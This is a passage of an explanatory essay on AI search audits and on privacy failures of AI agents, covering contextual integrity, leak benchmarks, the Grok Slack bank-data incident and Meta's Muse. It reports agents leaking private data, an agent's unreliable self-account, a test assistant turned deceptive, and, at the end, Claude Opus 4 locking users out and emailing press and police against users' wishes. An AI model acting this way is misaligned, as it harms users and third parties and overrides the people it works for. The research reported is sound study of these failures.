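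Many of these omissions are harmless because the pages repeat each other or have little to do with the question. But Bridget cannot tell whether the system dropped a page because it added nothing or because it contradicted the others. Outsiders can also plant pages designed to be cited, and operators can instruct the model to prefer certain sources.

A ranked list leaves sources out too. Hardly anyone looks at the second page of Google's results, so a site in fifteenth place is nearly as invisible as one that an AI system discarded. But readers can compare the results on the first page. If two hospitals give different dates for starting squats, a list shows both hospitals by name, while an AI answer might report the disagreement, give a range or pick one date. Bridget could use her training to judge between the hospitals herself. Her patients might prefer a system that compares them on their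 behalf, if it does so well.

### How the operator decides when an answer appears

Google decides which searches get an AI Overview, so the feature is closer to an imposed default than to delegation. To measure how those decisions changed, Aral, Li and Zuo (*The Rise of AI Search*, 2026) ran about 12,000 English-language queries in seven countries in autumn 2024, repeated them there in late summer 2025, and then extended the test to 243 countries. Overviews spread from 7 countries to 229, and in the United States the share of queries that produced one rose from 42% to 67%. Because the wording of the queries stayed the same, changes in how people search cannot explain these differences.

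The sharpest change was in Covid queries. In the original seven countries, Overviews answered 1% of them in 2024 and 66% in 2025. The 2025 figure is close to the rate for other health queries, which rose from 51% to roughly 72%. The jump suggests that someone lifted a restriction on the topic. Aral and colleagues write that companies rarely announce such decisions, and they detected this one only because they had asked the same questions the year before. The Covid answers displayed references only half the time, compared with 92% for other topics.

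Aral and colleagues link the change to Donald Trump's executive order ending government efforts to curb Covid misinformation online, which he signed on the first day of his second term. The evidence for that link is weak because it rests on 74 queries and two snapshots more than nine months apart, so the change could have come before or after the order. Google may also have judged that the topic had become less sensitive or that its model had improved. Whatever the reason, people with questions about Covid began to get a different kind of answer without asking for it.

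Xu and colleagues studied what triggers an Overview by submitting 55,393 trending searches to Google from one location in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An Overview appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the others. The rate was 7.5% for politics and 26.6% for health. Google has said it holds back Overviews on sensitive or fast-changing topics, but it does not publish the criteria.

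Their overall rate was 13.7%, far below the 67% that Aral and colleagues found in the United States. This does not mean that Google cut back, because two thirds of the queries in the earlier audit were questions, compared with fewer than 8% in the later one. Records of people's own searches better reflect everyday exposure. Chapekis and colleagues found Overviews on about 18% of searches in March 2025. Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, found them on about 42% of participants' searches in an experiment in early 2026. Some of that rise may come from the different samples, because the first was a representative panel and the second was made up of paid volunteers who used Chrome on a desktop computer.

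### Which sources reach the answer

AI search engines give readers fewer sources than ordinary search engines, and often different ones. Zhang and colleagues ran 55,936 queries from the summer of 2025 on six AI search engines and on Google and Bing. The AI engines linked to an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 for the ordinary engines. Of all the websites found, 37% appeared only in AI answers and 38% in both kinds of result. Some answers had no links, including 38% of those from Google's Gemini and 82% of those from xAI's Grok. The audit covered only the links users could see, so it cannot show how many pages the systems read but did not link to.

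Google describes its AI Overviews as backed by "top web results". Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the sites cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Those sites averaged 0.757 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.724 for cited sites that were also on the first page. But readers who check Overviews against the first page of results will not find all the sites they cite.

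Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared several systems in *Answer Bubbles*, using 11,000 questions people had typed into Google. They listed the 100 sites each system cited most often. The lists for AI Overviews and ordinary Google results overlapped by 68%, but the list for a GPT model with web search overlapped with each of them by only about 25%. The GPT model took 27% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference works and almost none from social media. AI Overviews took about 10% from reference works and 8.5% from social media and forums.

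Huang and colleagues call the result an "answer bubble". It depends on which product someone uses, whereas a filter bubble depends on the person's past behaviour. Someone who always asks the same assistant will not find out which sources another would have cited. Different sources can still support the same answer, as when two encyclopedias give the same date, and the study did not test how often the answers contradicted each other. The GPT model it tested, GPT-4o-mini, is also an older one, so the exact overlap may no longer hold.

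Researchers disagree about whether AI search favours large websites. Aral and colleagues found that Overviews linked more often than ordinary results to the 1,000 most visited sites and less often to smaller ones. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, the typical site in ordinary Google results ranked 746th in popularity. The typical site was less popular in five of the six AI engines, including Google's conversational AI Mode, and slightly more popular in ChatGPT, at 713th. Xu and colleagues found that Overviews spread their links more widely than the first page of results, with the five most frequent sites supplying 20% of links compared with 47%. This doesn't show whether Overviews favour popular sites, since a system can link to many sites and still favour popular ones. The effect on small publishers probably varies by product.

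### Two audits that disagree about credibility

Aral and colleagues concluded that AI Overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary search, while Xu and colleagues concluded that the cited sources are more credible than the other links on the page. The audits differ in several ways that could have affected their conclusions.

| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Autumn 2024 and August to November 2025 | March and April 2026 |
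| Queries | Mostly questions from existing research collections, in up to 243 countries | Trending searches, half of them about sports, in the United States |
| Comparison set | Ordinary results on the first page | All links on the first page, about 32 per search |
| Credibility measure | Ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, sorted into high and low | A score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings |
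| Share with a rating | 19% of sites in Overviews, 21% in ordinary results | 60% of links in Overviews, 49% on the first page |
| Result | Overviews cite more low-credibility sites | Overviews average 0.732, the first page 0.611 |

The choice of ratings probably explains only part of the conflict. Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with factual-accuracy ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources, and the advantage for Overviews remained. It disappeared under a measure based on how news sites link to each other. Aral and colleagues also counted "medium" sites as low in credibility, and a different cutoff might have changed their result.

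The choice of links to compare Overviews with makes a larger difference. Half the first-page links that Xu and colleagues collected led to platforms such as YouTube and Facebook, where anyone can post, compared with 14% of the links in Overviews, so the full first page was an easy standard to beat. When the researchers used only the first ten links for each search, the credibility advantage of Overviews shrank from 0.110 to 0.034. Overviews scored 0.017 lower than the first three links and 0.037 lower than the top link alone. For people who would have clicked on one of the top results, the sources in an Overview are no more credible and may be slightly less so.

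This does not fully reconcile the audits, because Aral and colleagues found a disadvantage even though they probably compared Overviews with about ten results per search. The topics also differed, four fifths of the sites in the earlier audit had no rating, and Google may have improved its selection by 2026. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run both sets of queries at the same time and score them the same way. For now, the evidence does not support a general claim that AI answers use better or worse sources than ordinary search.

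Zhang and colleagues also found no overall gain in credibility. Most of the AI engines scored between Google and Bing, and Gemini scored lowest. Wikipedia made up almost a third of the rated sites, and Media Bias/Fact Check gives it a middling score, so an engine's average depends heavily on how often it cites Wikipedia. A reader who considers Wikipedia reliable might rank the engines differently.

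### Whether the sources support the text

An AI answer can cite a credible source and still misreport it. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 single factual claims and compare each claim with the pages its Overview cited. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked support: 7.0% did not appear on any cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages contradicted each other. One Overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the page it cited said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

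The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%. The researchers could not check pages on social media, and if those pages supported every disputed claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed before the software could collect the cited pages. The checking was fairly reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. An average Overview contains about 13 claims, so even a 5.3% rate means roughly two unsupported claims for every three Overviews. These claims are unevenly spread, though, and 42% of Overviews had none.

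Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%. Xu and colleagues also found that claims in answers with highly rated sources were not much more likely to be supported, so choosing better websites would not be enough to fix the problem.

Older systems seem to have done worse. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of four AI search engines in which the citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements. That audit covered different products and used a different method, so the gap between the two figures does not measure how much the technology has improved.

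This kind of check tests whether the source supports what the answer says, so it can miss what the answer leaves out. Bridget's answer could easily pass, because the cited page does recommend the exercises, though only for patients under sixty. The high score for health therefore doesn't show that health answers are safe to follow. Huang and colleagues also cite an audit of searches about pregnancy and baby care, which found that Overviews rarely included medical safeguards.

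Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring what goes missing by splitting a sample of answers into single facts and estimating how many of those facts each cited source supported. In Overviews, sources from social media and forums supported 22 percentage points less of the answer than the average cited source. An Overview can list a Reddit thread beside a Wikipedia article but take most of its content from Wikipedia, so the list of links makes the answer look more varied than it is. The researchers do not claim that social media and forum sources deserved more space, since they may have been less relevant or repeated what other sources said.

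Merging can also remove signs of doubt. Tentative words such as "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when the GPT model answered from memory, 1.5% when it searched the web and 1.0% in AI Overviews. Words of certainty also became rarer, but by less. Huang and colleagues suggest that the answers sound more confident than their sources justify. But they did not compare the wording with the sources, and the short sentences in Overviews leave little room for tentative words.

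Aral and colleagues measured a different kind of loss. They used a language model to estimate how similar in meaning the sentences of an Overview were to each other, and did the same for the short extracts under ordinary search results. The variety of a text is an average over all pairs:

variety = average of (1 − similarity)

If an answer has three sentences and the similarities between each pair are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its variety is the average of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which is 0.3. Overviews scored lower than ordinary results on every topic, even after the researchers used software to paraphrase both and reduce differences in writing style. A low score might mean that the Overview left out a viewpoint, or that it stayed on topic while the ordinary results did not, and the measure does not distinguish between the two.

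### What people click when an answer appears

The links in an AI answer let readers check it, but few people use them. Chapekis and colleagues recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits. They also ended their browsing session more often on pages with an Overview (26% of visits, compared with 16%).

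These figures show an association, so Overviews may not have caused the whole difference. For example, someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound is likely to get an Overview and is also unlikely to need a website. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for query length, query form and individual habits, but they could not adjust for everything people wanted from a search.

Agarwal and Sen ran a randomised experiment in January and February 2026, with 1,065 people taking part for up to two weeks. Their browser extension left Google unchanged for one group, removed the Overviews and moved the ordinary results up for another, and made a third use AI Mode for every search. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who could not, a fall of 38%. The two groups clicked about equally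 often on searches that did not trigger an Overview, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. PPC Land reported that a June revision of the paper put the fall at 39.8%.

The loss was concentrated in searches where the Overview appeared at the top of the page, and the first three results lost the most clicks. Ad clicks did not change. In an article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen write that links inside Overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks. People who clicked through stayed on the websites about as long whether or not they had seen Overviews, which conflicts with Google's claim that Overviews send websites better visits.

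Participants who lost their Overviews rated the quality of their searches and the ease of finding information about the same as those who kept them. This is evidence against Overviews having a large benefit, at least one that people notice. But satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, and the published results do not show which group found more correct answers.

Many of the people assigned to AI Mode dropped out, and some tried to get around the restriction with other browser extensions. This makes the group's results unreliable, but it also suggests that some people who accept an AI summary above their search results object when it replaces the results.

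Fewer clicks may eventually affect which sources exist. Xu and colleagues found that at least half the pages cited in Overviews carried advertising, which earns money only when someone visits. If publishers respond by producing less, AI systems will have less to draw on. This effect is plausible, but none of these studies followed publishers for long enough to test it.

### Speed, accuracy and trust

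Aral and colleagues summarise two randomised experiments that Spatharioti and colleagues published in 2025. People using AI search took about half as long to finish their tasks and needed fewer queries than people using ordinary search. They were about as accurate when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Highlighting the system's confidence reduced this overreliance without slowing people down.

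Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, measured both the benefit and the risk of using an AI assistant. They asked 917 people questions about videos on subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had access to the videos. For some of the participants with an assistant, it was helpful for two rounds and then gave false answers in the third.

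With the longer videos and no AI, people who watched the relevant part answered about 86% of questions correctly, compared with about 50% for people who skipped it. With the helpful assistant, people who skipped that part still got about 85% right. Participants with the assistant also finished the longer tasks 25% faster.

When the assistant gave false answers, accuracy dropped to around 20% among people who had not watched the relevant part. Among those who had watched it, accuracy was only 5 to 9 percentage points lower than among people who had no AI. Yet average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5, whether people had no assistant, a helpful one or a deceptive one.

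An assistant that turns deceptive after two honest rounds is a harsher test than ordinary search, where errors are scattered among correct answers. People also chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in general. The experiment still shows why average accuracy is not enough to judge delegation. A person who trusts a mostly correct system will usually do well, but may be just as confident when it fails.

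In a large experiment by Li and Aral (2025), people trusted AI search results more when the results included links, even if the links were wrong or invented. The effect was stronger among people with less education and those who did not work in technology. Since people rarely open the links, they may take a citation as proof that someone has checked the claim.

AI search may also affect which questions people ask. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) compared conversational AI search with ordinary search. People who used the AI asked for and read a narrower range of views, according to Aral and colleagues, and answers that expressed an opinion tended to reinforce what the person already believed. The experiments used early systems, so they are better evidence that conversation can encourage one-sided questions than of how strongly current products do so. In a 2025 experiment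 cited by Xu and colleagues, AI summaries on mock search pages shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies.

Møller and colleagues describe experiments in the United States and Britain in which people who used chatbots to look up political information learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google Search. Chatbots can therefore add to the knowledge of people who would otherwise have looked nothing up. People who would have searched anyway mainly save time, and may use some of it to open the sources when the answer matters.

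## Machines that choose who receives information

Machines choose who receives information about people, as well as what information people receive through feeds and AI answers. Online advertising auctions have sent people's information to others on a huge scale since around 2010, long before AI agents could answer email for them.

### The advertising auction

Suppose Bridget opens a news article about recovering from knee surgery. While the page loads, the site's software sells each ad space in an auction that takes a fraction of a second.

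1. The site's software writes a bid request, a short message that describes the space and the person about to see it. The request can include the address of the page, the type of device, the person's location and an identifier that lets companies recognise the same phone or browser elsewhere.
2. An advertising exchange, which runs the auction, sends the request to many possible bidders.
3. Each bidder looks up the identifier in its own records, estimates what it is worth to show Bridget an advertisement, and replies with a price.
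4. The exchange picks a winner, whose advertisement appears on the page.

Only one company wins the space, but every bidder receives the data and could keep it. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Mobilewalla, a data broker, of collecting people's locations from bid requests even when it had not won the auction. Bridget may have clicked "accept" on a banner, but she could not realistically have known which companies would learn she was reading about knee surgery.

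The exchange sends the request to companies because they have signed up to bid, and no step of the auction checks whether a particular company ought to know what she reads. An AI agent writes a separate message for each recipient, so it could give each one only the information they need, but it would have to judge what is appropriate to share with each of them.

### Five parameters of a flow

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed a test for this in her article "Privacy as Contextual Integrity" (2004). A flow violates privacy when it departs from the norms of the setting the information came from. Five parameters describe each flow in the formal version of the theory, which Ebead, Formanek and Leibo use in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026):

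- the **sender**, who passes the information on
- the **recipient**, who gets it
- the **subject**, whom it is about
- the **type of information**, such as a diagnosis or a home address
- the **transmission principle**, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence" or "because the law requires it".

A change in any one of them can make an appropriate flow inappropriate. Suppose Omar, one of Bridget's patients, has a hospital appointment on Tuesday morning, when he was due to be at work and then catch a flight. He asks his agent to let everyone know. Omar is the subject of every message, and the agent sends them all on his behalf.

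| Recipient | Transmission principle | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Staff tell their manager when they will be away | He will be absent on Tuesday morning | The hospital department and the reason for the visit |
| Airline | Passengers supply what the airline needs to change a booking | The new travel date and any help he needs on board | The appointment itself |
| Spouse | Partners confide in each other | The time, the place and the reason | Anything he has chosen to keep to himself |

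These answers depend on the details. If the airline waives its fee for passengers with a medical reason, sharing proof of the appointment becomes appropriate, because the airline needs it for the change Omar wants. If Omar and his wife have separated, he may not want her to know about the appointment at all.

Contextual integrity is different from secrecy, which divides facts into those people may share and those they may not. Omar's appointment isn't a secret, since the hospital, his wife and probably his physiotherapist know about it. A system that had to label it "secret" or "not secret" would either keep it from his wife or risk sending it to his manager. Goel and Gurevych make this point in *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests whether agents can tell a family group from a colleague.

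Even if Omar has agreed to let the agent read his calendar, that consent does not make it appropriate for the agent to pass everything in it to his employer. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies the same reasoning to chatbots with long-term memory. Someone who asks for health advice expects the details to stay in that setting, even if the same chatbot later helps with work. European data protection law covers part of this concern, because it requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and restricts later uses that are incompatible with them. However, the legal idea of a purpose does not capture all five parameters.

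An information flow can also be appropriate without consent. A hospital that must report certain infections to a public health authority does not need the patient's permission. In other cases, consent is the transmission principle, as when a doctor releases records only if the patient agrees.

### Whether the theory still works for agents

In March 2026, thirty experts met in Valencia to discuss the security and privacy of AI agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts disagreed about contextual integrity. Some wanted to discard the theory because agents act in places that do not yet have well-defined norms. Others thought the basic idea was sound but that researchers needed new ways to apply it.

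The critics have a good case when a single instruction sets off a chain of actions across several services. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another, leaving the first restaurant with the address. People have norms about what diners tell restaurants, but not about how many restaurants an agent may tell while it looks for a table. Agents may also help create the norms by which people later judge them. If most agents send a home address with every booking, restaurants and diners may come to treat that as normal.

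But most of the failures that researchers have measured are much simpler. For example, a colleague who is sent the office shopping list clearly should not also receive someone's medical notes. Contextual integrity already gives the right answer here, so the difficulty is getting agents to act on it, not developing a new theory.

### How an agent comes to over-share

An agent needs broad access to be useful. To write an update for a manager, it may read the user's inbox, calendar, notes and to-do list, which hold information from many parts of her life. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this a particularly acute problem for agents that work across people's private and professional lives, because they can carry information between settings that their users keep apart. A human assistant with the same access would usually know, without being told, to leave a dentist's reminder out of the update.

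Vague instructions leave more for the agent to guess. In one test by Goel and Gurevych, a user who was going out asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to check his to-do list and send Nora a quick message with what remained. The model counted every unchecked task as "remaining" and sent her all twelve. Four were inappropriate to send her, including items about a vet and a dry-cleaner. The instruction permitted that reading, but a person who knew why Nora wanted the update would have left those items out.

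An agent can also be wrong about who will read its output. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on everyday office and family tasks. When asked to schedule a meeting to dismiss an employee, the agent told that employee about a covert investigation and the plan to cut off their access. Calendar descriptions and group threads are especially risky because the person writing may have one reader in mind while the software shows the text to everyone on the list.

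A message can omit a sensitive fact and still let the recipient work it out. If Omar's agent tells his manager only that he will be at a certain address on Tuesday, and the only thing there is a cancer clinic, the manager can infer that he is going to the clinic. A filter that searches outgoing text for medical terms would miss this. Jenkins and colleagues give a more ordinary example of an assistant that reveals when a home is empty by scheduling pet-care deliveries. To avoid such leaks, an agent has to consider what the recipient already knows as well as what the message contains.

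### The bank balances in the company Slack

In autumn 2026 the technology founder Shane Mac learned from an employee that his checking and savings balances were in a message on his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. The message also listed his recurring bills and the costs of a building project. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, an article by a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, traces the message to Grok Bot, an agent made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Mac had one Grok Bot called "Personal CFO", which could read his bank accounts, and another called "Chief of Staff", which had access to the company's Slack. He thought he had kept his personal and work information separate.

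Mac wrote on X that the post appeared under his own name, and Tangermann (2026) quotes him in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*. Other executives could see the post for about two hours, according to *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, a short report in the Austrian newspaper Heute.

The reports give different causes. Mint reports that the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and that Mac later wrote that it had handled an ambiguous instruction badly. Heute, citing the German magazine t3n, reports that the finance bot had no access to Slack but could communicate with the bot that did. That bot apparently chose the executive channel as a suitable place for a report from a "CFO". *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) adds that the agents shared one cloud computer. These accounts can all be true, because a shared computer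 could have let the report reach the work agent, which then picked the wrong channel. They are harder to reconcile with Mac's first statement that nobody had prompted the post.

The main evidence is Mac's posts and what SpaceXAI's staff told him, and nobody has published an independent examination of the logs. The agent apologised for choosing the wrong audience, but agents can give false accounts of what they shared, so its explanation is not conclusive. SpaceXAI told Mac that it had fixed the problem.

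The bank connection was read-only. PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) describes this as a feature of the product, which connects accounts without giving Grok the user's banking password. Read-only access stops an agent from moving money, but it does not limit whom the agent tells about the balance. Of the five parameters, the subject, the information and the sender matched those in the monthly summary Mac wanted, and only the recipient was wrong.

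Giving each agent a separate job did not keep information separate, because it could pass between the agents. *Regulating AI Agents* raises this concern about people who use one agent for their calendar, another for their finances and a third for browsing. These users need to know whether their agents can exchange information.

### From quizzes to agents at work

Researchers began by testing whether language models could recognise inappropriate flows of information. In 2024 Mireshghallah and colleagues published ConfAIde, a set of short fictional situations and tasks. GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of the cases where people would not have, and ChatGPT did so in 57%.

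PrivacyLens, published by Shao and colleagues later that year, tested models' actions as well as their knowledge of privacy norms. It gave a model the record of an agent partway through a task and had it take the final action, such as writing an email. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%. AgentDAM, published in 2025, tested whether agents using websites gave away more personal data than their task required.

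Staab and colleagues point out that PrivacyLens supplied all the information in advance and assessed only one action, while AgentDAM covered single tasks. Real agents have to find the relevant information among many unrelated items, and they learn more about their users with every task.

Goel and Gurevych designed AgentCIBench to be closer to everyday use. Each of its 117 scenarios fills a set of apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list, with invented information about a user. The user then makes an ordinary request, such as asking the agent to tell a colleague which office supplies are on a shopping list that also contains personal items. Including any item that the message should leave out counts as a leak, and the agent completes the task only if it includes every required item.

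In the main test, 12 of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. The table shows five of them. Its last column leaves out scenarios the agent refused, because an agent that refuses everything would never leak.

| Agent | Completed | Refused | Leaked, of all scenarios | Leaked, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 1.7% | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 41.9% | 18.8% | 32.4% |
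| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 15.4% | 46.2% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.6% | 0.0% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

GPT-5.4 leaked information in 32.4% of the scenarios it attempted. It attempted only 58.1% of all scenarios, which lowered its overall leak rate to 18.8%, similar to Opus 4.7's. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the most tasks and also leaked the most. Users who choose an agent by its task completion rate therefore learn little about how carefully it shares information.

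These percentages don't show how often agents leak information in daily life. Goel and Gurevych found the scenarios with an automated search that favoured those in which other models completed the task and leaked. The scenarios are therefore harder than a random sample of requests, so the percentages are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting an individual user's risk.

The main test also gave agents the contents of the apps as structured text, so they did not have to operate the apps. When Goel and Gurevych had the two Claude models operate the apps themselves, Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other output, and Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. Both rates are higher than in the main test, but the numbers are too small for a precise comparison. Leaks persisted when agents worked without screenshots, so the problem seems to be the amount of unrelated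 information the agent sees, not the screen layout.

### How small errors add up

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still be likely to leak something over a month of use. If p is the chance of a leak in one message and n is the number of messages, and each message is independent of the others, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has a 2% chance of leaking information, the chance of at least one leak in 50 messages is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An agent that sends ten messages a day would send 50 in a five-day working week.

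Real errors are not fully independent. If an agent leaks mainly when it deals with one group thread, its leaks will cluster, so some users will have several in 50 messages and more users will have none. The average stays at one leak per 50 messages.

PrivacyBench, the benchmark that Staab and colleagues built alongside their defence, tests agents on 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, with new emails, notes and calendar entries arriving between tasks. For every sensitive fact, the benchmark has a hidden list of the people who may know it. Six models used as ordinary agents handled 68.1% to 89.5% of single tasks without a privacy failure, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences.

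If failures were independent, a success rate of 89.5% per task would give a 51% chance of completing all six tasks without a failure, and a rate of 68.1% would give a 10% chance. The benchmark results are only slightly better, which suggests that failures cluster a little, but not enough to help much.

A completed task can also hide a leak from the user. In the trial of OpenClaw, Staab and colleagues found 87 privacy failures in 240 steps, and in 67 of those failures the agent had done what the user asked. A user who checked only whether the meeting was in the calendar or the itinerary had gone out would have found nothing wrong.

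### When someone asks for the information

In AgentCIBench nobody tries to obtain the private items. Ebead and colleagues studied conversations in which one language model plays a person with private information and another plays someone who wants it. They varied whether the situation called for the information and whether the person asking was entitled to it. For a buyer's home address on an online marketplace, this gives four cases:

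- Another shopper asks for the address during a discussion about laptops.
- A courier company's employee asks in the same discussion, although there is no delivery to arrange.
- The buyer has ordered something, but a member of the retailer's marketing team asks.
- The buyer has ordered something, and the delivery team asks.

The buyer should give the address only to the delivery team. Ebead and colleagues included a case where sharing is right, which avoided rewarding a model that always refuses.

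In the basic set-up, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the holders of information never gave it to people in the shopper's position and always gave it to people in the delivery team's position. They were more likely to give it to the wrong person when a real process required the information than when the person merely had a relevant job, apparently because a genuine need made the wrong recipient more convincing.

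In one conversation, a scammer posed as an immigration officer and asked a woman for her Social Security number. When she asked for proof of his identity, he said she had to give him the number to access the portal where she could check. After he warned that a delay would threaten her immigration status, she gave him the number.

The models in these conversations played people, not assistants, so the results are only indirect evidence about how agents would respond. They suggest a reason for mistakes like the one Bridget's agent made. The insurer really needed the treatment dates, but the patient's employer was in the same thread. An agent that checks only whether a request is genuine will not detect a recipient who has no part in it. Outsiders can exploit agents more directly by hiding instructions in material the agents read, but over-sharing also occurs without such attacks.

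### Which defences help, and what they cost

Goel and Gurevych tested three kinds of instruction on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The first told the agent to read only what the task required and to leave out neighbouring items. The second gave it four things to consider, including whether an item was necessary and whether it suited the recipient. The third required the agent to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing anything. They also tested a separate model that removed sensitive material from finished drafts.

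| Defence, averaged over three agents | Scenarios with a leak | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 63.3% |
| Instructions (range of the three) | 12.5–15.4% | 79–86% |
| Separate filter | 10.2% | 22.5% |

The filter allowed the fewest leaks, but it made most of the messages useless because it had no information about the task and removed items the recipient needed. The instructions reduced leaks almost as much, and the agents completed more tasks than before. One possible reason is that first working out who will read a message also helps an agent choose what to put in it. However, the instruction to read only what the task required made some answers less detailed.

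Staab and colleagues found that instructions helped much less. A basic privacy prompt changed the share of tasks without a privacy failure by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it made things worse with some models. The two benchmarks differ in several ways, so the cause of the difference in results is uncertain. In PrivacyBench, agents have to search for information over a series of tasks, while the main version of AgentCIBench presents everything at once. The wording may also matter, since a general reminder to protect privacy leaves the agent to work out what that means, whereas the more successful prompts made it consider a specific recipient.

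PrivacyFlow, the defence that Staab and colleagues propose, also makes the agent plan before it acts. The agent rates how sensitive the information is, traces where it came from and why, and predicts what each recipient could infer from it. It then compares the remaining risk with the benefit to the user and, depending on the result, carries out a reduced version of the plan, blocks the plan or asks the user. With PrivacyFlow, the share of completed sequences without a detected privacy failure rose by 22 to 55 percentage points across the six models.

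The agents still completed most of their tasks with PrivacyFlow. Letting it ask the user when it was uncertain could help it complete more tasks with authorisation, but the user then had to make some of the decisions she had delegated. The questions help only if she reads them before answering. The researchers also tested their own defence on their own benchmark and used language models to detect the leaks, so others need to confirm the size of the improvement.

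For Bridget, the easiest improvement would be to instruct the agent to name every recipient of a message and state why each one needs each fact. That would probably have revealed that the employer's address was in the CC line. It would take a little time per message, but the test results give no reason to expect it to make the agent less useful.

### People who never chose the agent

Much of what an agent shares is about someone other than its user. The patient whose divorce appeared in Bridget's message to the insurer had not chosen the agent, did not know about it and had no settings to change. In a test by Goel and Gurevych, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included confidential personnel information about three employees in an update for their manager's colleague. In the OpenClaw trial, the agent told a food bank coordinator about a volunteer's recovery from addiction.

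An agent can affect these people even when it sends nothing. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* describes a Reuters investigation of Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. A Meta employee reported that Muse reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had not knowingly connected to Muse. Reuters, Signal and the AI Now Institute found in tests that Muse could read Signal messages through its permission to see notifications on Android phones, and through accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac.

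Meta replied that Muse could reach other apps only through permissions that users had explicitly granted. Even if that is true, those permissions do not cover the sister, who had granted nothing and had sent her message through an encrypted app. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent should count when an agent affects people who have never interacted with it. An agent could not get consent from everyone mentioned in a mailbox, and it could not do its job if it ignored every message from someone who had not agreed to its use. Contextual integrity is more practical because the test is whether each use of the information fits the setting. A reminder to reply to a sister probably does, provided the message goes no further. Passing the message to Meta for another purpose would be a different flow.

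People have mixed reactions to an agent that shares information about others. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 169 people to judge messages in 60 scenarios that broke ordinary privacy norms. Each participant took the position of the sender, the recipient or the subject of the information. Some imagined that a person had written the messages, and others imagined that the sender's AI agent had. For each scenario, participants saw nine versions of the message, which varied in detail and in how easily a reader could identify the subject.

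In one scenario, a participant imagined that a friend's agent was telling a mutual friend about the participant's recent traumatic experience. The participant accepted the versions that described the experience in general terms and rejected the more detailed ones. Rules that only allow or forbid a topic would treat all these versions the same way.

Participants were less willing to accept names and other identifying details when an agent did the sharing. This was especially true of recipients and of senders who were sharing their own information. But when the information was about someone else, recipients were more willing to accept a detailed message from an agent than from a person, as long as it did not identify the subject. People seem to object more to an agent naming the person involved than to the use of an agent itself.

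These were judgements about imagined messages, and real recipients might react differently. Leaving out a name also gives less protection than it seems to. In an office of five people, a message about "a colleague who is going through a divorce" identifies someone. To apply these preferences, an agent would need to estimate how much the recipient could work out, which current agents often cannot do.

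### When the user does not want the disclosure

The disclosures described so far were mistakes from the user's point of view, but in tests that Anthropic reported in May 2025, a model deliberately disclosed information against the wishes of the people it worked for. The system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's capabilities and safety, describes scenarios in which users were doing something seriously wrong. When testers gave the model command-line access and told it to act boldly or take initiative, it frequently locked users out of systems or emailed the press and the police. In one example, it wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration about falsified data from a drug trial.

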